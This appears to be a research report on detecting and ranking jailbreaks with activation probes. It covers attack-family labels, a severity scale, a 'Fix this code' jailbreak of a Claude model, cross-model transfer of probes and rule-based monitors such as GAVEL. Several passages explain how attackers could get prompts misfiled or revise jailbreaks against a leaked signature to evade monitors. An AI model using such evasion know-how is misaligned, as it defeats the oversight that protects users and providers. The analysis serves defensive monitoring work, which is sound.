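Attackers can usually tell when a service blocks an answer, but they normally don't see the family label shown to a reviewer, so they can't easily tell whether a change has moved their prompt into a different family. Some techniques are also hard to disguise. A Base64 request, for example, has to stay in Base64 for the encoding to work. Both points make it less likely that attackers will deliberately get their prompts misfiled, especially if the provider keeps its labels private and avoids responding to different families in visibly different ways.

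Accidental misfiling may be a bigger problem than deliberate misfiling. An attacker who revises a prompt to lower its harm score also moves it away from the examples used to train the family classifier. The monitor may still flag the revised prompt, but the family label would be close to a guess.

No published study appears to have tested either kind of misfiling. Derya and Sunar come closest, pointing out that JBShield chooses a layer to inspect for each attack family and so implicitly assumes that the defender already knows the family. In such a system, a wrong label could cause the monitor to miss an attack, not just misfile it. But their experiments cover only one family, so they can't show how often labels are wrong. RTV doesn't need to know the family because it is calibrated on harmless and plainly harmful prompts, without any jailbreaks, but it also can't name the technique.

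The labels from Anthropic's self-assessment raise the same issue. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the self-assessment flags the conversations that a stronger classifier flags. That rate doesn't show whether an attacker could get a serious conversation labeled with the wrong harm type or a low priority score.

A bounty programme could test family labels at little extra cost. Cunningham and colleagues required participants in their later campaigns to document how they developed their attacks, which would give researchers a record of the technique that is independent of any monitor. Researchers could compare a probe's labels and a language model's labels with that record, for each tester's early and later attempts. The programme could also reward a second group of testers for getting flagged under the wrong family, with and without seeing the label.

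Such a test would have far more data than the search for high-risk vulnerabilities, which produced 21 discoveries across four campaigns, because it needs only flagged attempts, including failures. About 80 independent attacks in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in label accuracy from 80% to 60%. Independent attacks would be hard to collect because a tester's successive attempts are often similar, so the researchers would need many testers more than many queries.

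## Using signatures to rank cases and respond to incidents

Even a correct family label doesn't determine how to respond to a flagged exchange. Suppose a user pastes code from a hospital's booking system into a coding assistant, says it is homework, and asks for a list of security holes. A probe flags the exchange and assigns it to the false-pretext family.

In the fastest response, the service automatically blocks the answer or passes the request to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. A language model can then reassess the exchange. If it also flags the exchange as suspicious, a person reviews it and may clear it or restrict or close the account. Engineers may also repair the safeguard so that the same trick no longer works for anyone.

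These responses need different amounts of evidence, because some mistakes cost more than others. If acting against a harmless user costs *C*, and failing to act against a harmful one costs *L*, acting is the better choice when the probability of harm *p* satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a mistaken fallback, 300 to wrongly closing an account, and 200 to letting a harmful exchange pass. A fallback is then worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.5%, and closing the account is worthwhile when it is above 60%. In the hypothetical service where 0.9% of flags are correct, a typical flag would justify a fallback, but its probability of harm is far too low to justify closing the account. Even in the group of encoded requests where 23% of flags are correct, a reviewer would need more evidence before closing an account.

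Severity can matter more than the family label when deciding whether to close an account. If the exchange might help someone build a biological weapon, *L* is set to 20,000, which lowers the threshold for closing the account to about 1.5%.

The label in the hospital case is also partly a guess, because a student with real homework could send the same prompt and produce the same activations. Anthropic classifies penetration testing and exploit development as "high-risk dual use". Whether such work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which a reviewer has to learn from the customer or the account's records.

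### Who the suspect is

OpenAI described a similar sequence of layers in October 2026, from activation probes to human responders. However, these layers mainly monitor the company's own AI agents for unauthorised actions, so the suspect is the model rather than a user attempting a jailbreak. Some responses that work in one case fail in the other.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what happens in external use when the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the service may ask the user to review the action before the model continues, while in the API the task stops. Asking the user makes sense if an agent has exceeded its instructions, but a user who had jailbroken the model would approve the action.

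OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. It trained the next model, Astra, to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and the company's monitors also consider more context for high-risk users. OpenAI can therefore respond to a suspicious account without closing it.

The monitoring for unauthorised actions covers all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external use of its models. Neither coverage figure shows how many flags reach a person or what happens to them.

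### The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

An episode in June 2026 shows how widely two judgments of the same jailbreak can differ. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of trusted partners access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Fortune (2026) reported that the technique consisted of the words "Fix this code."

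The US government learned of Amazon's report. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic's chief executive that both models would be subject to export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

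*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic then tested other models, and that weaker ones such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

On this evidence, Anthropic judged the jailbreak minor. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe. Anthropic calls the blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin, and it had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The Amazon technique got a request from inside the margin past the classifiers. A more serious jailbreak would have obtained a specific kind of harmful help, and the most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, would have obtained a whole range of it.

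Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic chose her and had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The comparison with other models is stronger evidence, because anyone with the report and access to those models could repeat it.

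Anthropic still repaired the safeguard. It worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure is for one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would do against someone who kept revising the request. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is a very common use of the model. For every million harmless coding requests, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate would interrupt another 1,000.

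### Scoring severity

During the episode, neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak technique on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
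| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find or obtain the technique more easily |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of expertise. For example, a jailbreak might require a prompting specialist to operate but produce output that helps even an expert hacker. It would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

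The four scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

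Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell. Every security scanner already detects the vulnerability, so the capability gain is 0 and the level is CJS-0. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it in December 2021, so the same jailbreak would have been more severe then.

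Because of the zero rule, a jailbreak's rating can depend heavily on whether it scores 0 or 1 for capability gain. The Amazon technique was short and apparently easy to use. If reviewers gave it 0 for capability gain because weaker models could do the same work, it would be CJS-0. If they gave it 1, its scores for ease and discoverability would also count, and the total could rise sharply. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the score for capabilities that weaker models share as "low", which could mean either 0 or 1.

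Severity levels also strongly affect the order of a queue. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If that factor is five, a case with a 5% chance of being CJS-3 should come before one with a 90% chance of being CJS-1, because its expected severity is higher (0.05 × 25 = 1.25, against 0.90 × 1 = 0.90). Sorting by the probability of harm alone would reverse their order.

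### What a signature could add on each axis

Anthropic's draft relies on people to score each technique and does not use activations, so how an activation signature might help has to be inferred from the definitions of the axes.

Breadth, the number of harm types a signature appears with, is the most promising basis for ranking cases. If a responder finds the same signature in requests for malware, phishing messages and stolen passwords, and confirms that the attempts succeeded, that suggests one technique works for several kinds of attack. This only holds if the signature is specific to one technique. Role-play appears with almost every harm type, but a single role-play prompt may not work for all of them.

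Signatures could also help estimate a jailbreak's discoverability. If a hundred unrelated accounts start using the same unusual disguise within a week, it is probably circulating. Seeing a technique in only one account is weaker evidence that it is obscure, since it may be common on another company's service.

To judge ease of weaponization, a responder would want to know how many tries the technique takes. A signature could link a user's successive attempts even when the wording changes. But Anthropic scores this axis assuming the attacker already has the technique, so the relevant attempts are those of people who copied it. The 60 failed prompts its inventor tried first would mostly be evidence about discoverability.

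Activations alone, however, are not enough to score capability gain, as the Log4Shell example shows. The model does the same thing in 2021 and today, so its activations could be the same too. If they are, any score computed only from them would also be the same, even though the correct score has fallen to 0. A responder has to compare the output with what other tools can do, as Anthropic did with the weaker models. A text monitor that reads only the exchange has the same limitation, but an investigator or an AI agent with access to other models could run the comparison.

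The same problem affects which requests Anthropic blocks. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, while allowing it to find easier ones. A request can therefore go from blocked to allowed when a competitor releases a better model.

In ranking, signatures may be most useful for finding earlier reviews of the same technique. If reviewers have already scored a technique, a new case with the same signature could start with those scores for breadth, ease and discoverability. Someone would still have to assess the capability gain for the new output. Otherwise, if a person used the Amazon technique to find a vulnerability that no other model could find, the case would inherit the rating of a minor jailbreak.

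### When a technique only seems to be spreading

Counting matches can greatly exaggerate how widespread a technique is. Suppose ten accounts use a new technique in 50 of a service's 10 million daily exchanges. A signature search finds 90% of them and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the other exchanges, so it returns 45 real matches and about 1,000 false ones. The false matches probably come from hundreds of accounts, so a responder who trusted the count would conclude that the technique was widespread.

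Subtracting the expected number of false matches helps only a little. Even if the responder knew the false-match rate exactly, the daily number of false matches would vary by about √1,000, or 32, so 45 real matches would barely stand out.

Searching only the flagged exchanges works much better. The service flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges a day, and at the same false-match rate the search would wrongly match only one of them. If the monitor flags 90% of the attacks, the search would still find about 40. The false-match rate would probably be higher among flagged exchanges, because many were flagged for resembling attacks, but even a rate ten times higher would produce only ten false matches. But the search cannot find attacks the monitor missed.

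The Amazon technique would be hard for any such search to find, because an ordinary programmer might also write "Fix this code," and its signature could look much like that of routine debugging. The extra false positives from Anthropic's new classifier suggest that the technique may be hard to distinguish from debugging using either text or activations.

### A score, a label or a reason

The information shown with a case also affects how quickly a reviewer can decide. With a harm score of 0.97, they know the case should come early in the queue, but they have to read the exchange to find out why. A label such as "role-play, 0.91" adds something they can check against the prompt and lets them handle similar cases together. A written reason can point to the evidence, for example "asks for the synthesis steps as a bedtime story after two refusals".

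Claude's self-assessments already include a reason alongside a priority score. A linear probe can't provide a reason, but its scores for individual tokens can direct a reviewer to the suspicious part of a long session.

Translating activations into text could offer both. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic is finding this translation tractable and that such tools are forming the basis of monitors it runs in production. The company does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

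Lindsey is mainly concerned with misbehaviour by models. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may miss more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because a text monitor can read the attacker's request in the prompt. A translation might still help if it showed how the model understood the request. In the hospital case, it might show that the model found the homework story implausible.

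A reviewer would have to treat such a statement cautiously. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method trains one model to write descriptions from which another can rebuild the activations. The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, so the two models could, in principle, come to rely on a phrase that helps with the reconstruction but means something different to a person. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they used independent methods to check their findings from audits of Claude.

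Translated activations are harder to check than a text monitor's reasons. If a text monitor writes that the user asked for synthesis steps, the reviewer can find the request in the transcript, but there may be nothing there to confirm a translated activation that mentions doubts about the user's homework story. It would be unwise to close an account on the basis of a translation alone. *Technical primer* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns more generally that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

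Translation also takes much more compute than running a probe, because the model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the one it describes. Translating every token's activations in a long session would be impractical. A provider could use a probe to find the few highest-scoring tokens and translate only those, which would be practical for a small queue of flagged exchanges.

### Finding past cases to repair a safeguard

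Engineers need examples to repair a safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes repairing a classifier that blocked too much, the opposite of Amazon's problem. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and those with both peaceful and dangerous uses. In testing, fallbacks on biology questions dropped by about 85%. The classifier still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

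When a new jailbreak is reported, searching past exchanges for the same signature could supply some of the data for training a classifier to detect it. The matches would show how real users vary the technique, and harmless exchanges with a similar signature would help the classifier avoid false positives. The search might also reveal accounts that had used the jailbreak before anyone reported it.

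To run the search, a responder would run the reported prompt through the guarded model, take its activation vector, and rank the stored vectors by cosine similarity to it. Suppose 50 of the 10,090 exchanges in a day's queue used the technique, and the engineers want to find 20 of them. If they read the queue in random order, they would expect to read about 3,960 exchanges, or 132 hours of work at two minutes each. If one in five of the top search results used the technique, they would need to read only 100 exchanges, which would take a little over three hours.

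To avoid running old conversations through the model again, the provider would have to save something much smaller than the full activations when each exchange takes place. The 128-number summary in Alfano and colleagues' probe would take 256 bytes at two bytes per number, or about 2.6 gigabytes a day for 10 million exchanges. However, the probe learned that summary to detect harm, so the summary may lack the information that distinguishes one technique from another. The search would then return other requests for the same kind of harm, even if they used different techniques.

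A search using text embeddings might save as much time as one using activations, and it needs only the stored text. The closest evidence for using activations is that the neurons Shone and Dunlap selected generally beat keyword and similarity search at detecting harmful content. But a search for a shared jailbreak technique would have to ignore the content.

The 99% and 85% figures from Anthropic's repairs describe classifiers before and after retraining, so they don't measure the benefit of family labels either. Piet and colleagues' weekly retraining shows that fresh labelled examples can improve a text monitor, but their labels recorded only whether a prompt was a jailbreak. To measure what signatures add, a provider could give two teams the same reported jailbreak and have one search by activations and the other by text embeddings. It could then compare how long each team took to collect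 enough confirmed examples, and how many attacks and harmless requests the repaired classifiers flagged.

Family labels may also be useful after the repair. OpenAI retests its safeguards against jailbreaks found in earlier testing to check that a new version hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability. The overall result can be misleading if one family dominates the collection. If 500 of 600 stored jailbreaks are versions of one role-play template, a safeguard that blocks only that template will pass 83% of the test. Reporting results separately for each family would show which ones the safeguard fails to block. Since the test prompts are already on file, a person or a language model could assign the labels without using activations.

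## Sharing attack signatures between models and organisations

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on others, so a provider that has repaired its own safeguard has reason to warn other companies. Security teams have long exchanged threat intelligence, meaning warnings about malware and break-ins. Providers could in principle exchange activation signatures too, but only in a form that works with another company's model.

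### What companies exchange today

In September 2026, Anthropic published a threat intelligence report on operations it had disrupted over the previous eight months. Most of the report describes individual cases, including who the attackers were, what they wanted and how they worked. Some cases include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as IP addresses and Telegram group IDs that other defenders can look for in their own records. Anthropic also shares some of its intelligence directly with authorities and other companies.

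Companies often use different names for the same thing. Anthropic calls one Russian espionage group GTG-20006 and links it to a group known publicly as Midnight Blizzard. The group took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to send malware to guests, a method Microsoft had described in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. The vocabulary for jailbreaks is even less settled, since there is no standard list of attack families and Anthropic's severity scale is still a draft.

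Indicators can also go out of date quickly. One attacker, GTG-20006, used AI agents to test its malware against security products and modify it until it went undetected. A description of a technique can remain useful for longer. Another attacker, GTG-50020, planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment and used them to extract the credentials stored there. It then used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. A warning from the first victim could have helped the others only if it had reached them almost immediately.

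Account details can even point to the wrong person. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, switching between them so the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. An activation signature would ideally match the attacker's technique whatever account, address or wording they used. Anthropic already uses threat intelligence to improve its own probes. After studying 832 banned accounts, it extended the probes to cover behaviour the study had linked to high-risk actors. But another company couldn't simply install those probes on a different model.

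### Why a vector from one model doesn't work in another

The most obvious obstacle is that activation vectors can differ in size between models, so a probe trained on vectors of 5,120 numbers won't work on vectors of 4,096. Even when the sizes match, the same position in the two vectors can mean different things.

Suppose two models represent the same information, but where the first represents a text as the vector *x*, the second represents it as *Qx*, where *Q* is a rotation. A probe with weights *w* computes *w*·*x* in the first model and *w*·*Qx* in the second. If *w* and *x* are both (1, 0), the score in the first model is 1. If *Q* is a quarter turn, the second model's vector is (0, 1) and the score is 0.

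In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved from one model to the other between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, although both models have the same number of layers and activation vectors with the same number of dimensions.

A signature can also stop working when a provider updates its own model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes on the updated models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights, did so in 43% of cases, and applying LoRA to a quantized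 model did so in 54%.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, 57% of results for personal-information probes showed a drop that large, compared with 36% for harmfulness probes and 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. No probe identified attack families, so it is unclear where such a probe would fall in this range.

The information usually survived the update. Probes retrained on the new activations recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a separate test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes that needed it by realigning the activations, without any new labels. These methods help a provider maintain its own signatures, but they are less useful to a company that receives a signature from a competitor, because that company has no access to the model the signature came from.

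### Describing a prompt by what it resembles

Relative representations avoid the problem of incompatible vectors by describing a text through its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. Each company runs the same *k* anchors through its own model, then describes a new input *x* as

*r*(*x*) = (cos(*x*, *a*₁), ..., cos(*x*, *a*ₖ)),

where *x* and each *a* are activation vectors from that company's model. The result always has *k* numbers, whatever the size of the model's vectors. Rotating all the vectors together changes none of the cosines.

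Suppose the anchors are a bedtime story and a Base64 string, and the new prompt has something in common with both. Model A's vectors have two numbers each, and model B's have three.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bedtime story, *a*₁ | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Base64 string, *a*₂ | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| New prompt, *x* | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1, 0) |
| *r*(*x*) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |

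In model B, the prompt's cosine with the story is 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and its cosine with the Base64 string is 0.6. These values match model A's exactly because model B's vectors are a rotated copy of model A's with an unused dimension added. A probe that subtracts the second value from the first therefore gives 0.2 in both models. Independently trained models are only partly similar, so organisations have to test whether a probe transfers between them.

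Bakker and Louizos made two changes to this basic method. They joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one vector, so they didn't have to match layers between models. They also used the angle between vectors instead of its cosine, so the prompt in the example would become (0.64, 0.93) in radians.

For the safety test, they had six models answer prompts from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. The guard model Llama Guard 3 labelled each answer safe or unsafe. They trained a probe on one model, using 600 anchors, and applied it unchanged to another. For each target, they chose the probe that had transferred best among the other models. They also tried three newer models. The table gives AUROC.

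| Probe applied to | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| The model it was trained on | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Another of the six models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Among the original six models, transfer kept about 85% of the probes' advantage over chance, but it was much weaker on Gemma and GPT-OSS. The BeaverTails figures for the three newer models are very uncertain because those models gave unsafe answers to at most 4.8% of the prompts, or about ten in a test set of 200. The losses were also larger when Bakker and Louizos measured recall at a 10% false-positive rate, and even that rate is far too high for a busy service.

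Transfer can fail even when the target model's activations contain the relevant information. A transferred probe that predicted whether GPT-OSS would solve a maths problem scored 0.524, while one trained on GPT-OSS scored about 0.785. A company that received the transferred probe would need labelled examples to discover that it didn't work, but one of the method's main attractions is avoiding the need for them.

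More encouragingly, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model itself. A probe trained on the larger model scored close to chance on the smaller one. The task was to predict the right answers to multiple-choice questions, so it isn't clear that the same would hold for jailbreaks. For example, a small model that can't decode Base64 may not represent an encoded request in the way a large model does.

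None of these tests involved attack families, for which topic could be a particular problem. In the earlier example, where topics are represented three times as strongly as techniques, an anchor that asks for malware through role-play would have a cosine of 0.9 with an encoded malware request but only 0.1 with a role-play request about fraud. Adding the plain malware request as a second anchor would help, because subtracting its cosine from the role-play anchor's gives about −0.05 for encoded malware and +0.10 for role-play fraud. A set of anchors for attack families should therefore probably include each topic with and without each technique.

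### When sending the prompt is easier

A company that is willing to share the jailbreak prompt doesn't need these methods, because the recipient can run the prompt through its own model to get a vector that fits that model. Relative representations would be more useful when the prompt contains a customer's private data, because the sender could share the list of similarities without the prompt.

However, that list would not be anonymous, because anyone with the anchors could see which ones the prompt resembled and probably guess its topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translations of activations included traits such as a user's occupation, which is another reason to treat numbers derived from activations as potentially private.

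Attackers could also use a leaked signature. If it transfers well between models, they could run it on an open model and revise a jailbreak until it no longer matches, much as GTG-20006 did with its malware. They could then try the result on a commercial service without having triggered any flags while revising it. A text monitor's instructions carry a similar risk if they leak. A signature that transfers poorly is less useful to attackers, but also less useful to other defenders.

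### Rules that other companies can reuse

In GAVEL, a research system presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, companies share text and rules instead of vectors. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) compares GAVEL's planned open collection of rules to the collections for Snort and YARA, widely used tools that detect network attacks and malware.

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, define 23 "cognitive elements", which are small units of what a model is doing or discussing. Examples are creating content, making a threat, telling someone to click on something, and personal information. A rule combines elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for phishing is:

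create content AND (tell someone to click or enter something OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information).

To build a detector for an element, a language model first writes several hundred short texts that express it. The monitored model is then told to revise each text while thinking about the element, and its activations are recorded as it writes. A small recurrent network is trained on these activations to recognise all 23 elements. In use, the network scores the model's output in segments of five tokens. A rule normally takes into account every element that has appeared in the conversation so far.

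GAVEL can also give a graded score to a rule that requires several elements. It takes the geometric mean of their probabilities, so one missing element is enough to keep the score low. If two required elements each have a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9. If one falls to 0.01, the score drops to about 0.09, while an ordinary average would be 0.46.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the rules on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The team used a third of the harmful conversations to set thresholds. The table gives averages for Mistral 7B.

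| Monitor | AUROC | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | under 1% |
| Activation classifier trained on each kind of misuse | 0.97 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, reading text | 0.87 | 3% |

The comparison with the activation classifier suggests that splitting misuse into smaller elements reduces false alarms. But GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, which probably made the test easier. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of harmless conversations from UltraChat, a public collection that was not written for this test. At that rate, a service with 10 million harmless exchanges a day would produce 880,000 false flags daily.

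Some of the rules are also very broad. The rule for election propaganda requires only that the model is creating content and that the subject is electoral politics, so it would match a school essay about an election.

When Rozenfeld and colleagues diluted harmful conversations with harmless chatter to evade detection, GAVEL still detected more than 85% in every category, while GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that encouraged delusions. GPT-4 is several generations old, so a current text monitor might do much better. Rozenfeld and colleagues did not test attackers who try to get harmful help without triggering GAVEL's elements, and left that to future work.

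GAVEL's rules describe harm types, although the paper lists them under the heading "attack pattern". A role-play request for a phishing email and an encoded request for the same email should both trigger the phishing rule, and the result would not distinguish them. In principle, someone could add elements for techniques, such as "writing as a fictional character" or "decoding a string", and combine them with the existing ones. Because the detector reads what the model generates, technique elements would probably work better for role-play, which continues into the answer, than for a false pretext, which may leave no trace there.

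Using a shared GAVEL rule also takes more work than using a shared malware rule. A YARA rule that matches a file on one computer will match the same file on any other, but a company that receives a GAVEL rule has to run the training texts through its own model, train a detector and set new thresholds. The same texts and rules worked on four open models from different developers, and mostly worked on conversations in Spanish and Mandarin. Smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations, so each company would have to measure its own false-positive rate.

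A written description of a new jailbreak is easier to share than GAVEL's rules or relative representations, because the recipient can add it to a prompted text monitor's instructions. GAVEL would be more useful to a company that wants to check every token, because it added less than 1% to the time Mistral 7B took to generate each token.

### Who can compute a signature

Only the organisation running a model can read its activations, and that organisation may not be the model's developer. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that for some customers who use Claude through Amazon or Google, the cloud company operates Anthropic's new safeguards and all the data stays in the cloud company's environment. Outside researchers can compute signatures on open models, but to test whether these transfer to a closed model, they need its host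 to run the anchors and share the results.

The host also needs permission to keep enough data to link one exchange with another. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage of conversations with its most capable models, even for business customers whose zero data retention agreements normally prevent storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason. In this attack, someone rewords the same request hundreds of times until a version gets through, and a monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect the pattern.

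Many companies in regulated industries struggled to use models on those terms. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative, which entered public testing in November. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's responses in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

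When the system finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" without prompts or responses for the customer's security staff. According to Pogorelec, nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. A new jailbreak found this way therefore can't become a training example for a probe unless the customer chooses to share it.

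Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's account mentions activations, so there is no public evidence that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards stores or uses them. The system may work entirely from text. Probes could still score each exchange while Claude answers, since that doesn't require keeping the conversation, but a later investigation would have only the text.

A provider might be able to keep a probe's result even when it can't keep the conversation. Anthropic, for example, still stores the results of its safety classifiers under its zero-retention agreements. A label such as "role-play, 0.91" would seem to count as such a result. A vector of several hundred numbers is a much less clear case, since it could reveal far more about what the customer wrote.

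OpenAI is developing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or responses, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The signal could include an attack-family label. Another company could use that label only if both companies defined the family the same way, and it would still need examples or a description of the technique to build a detector.
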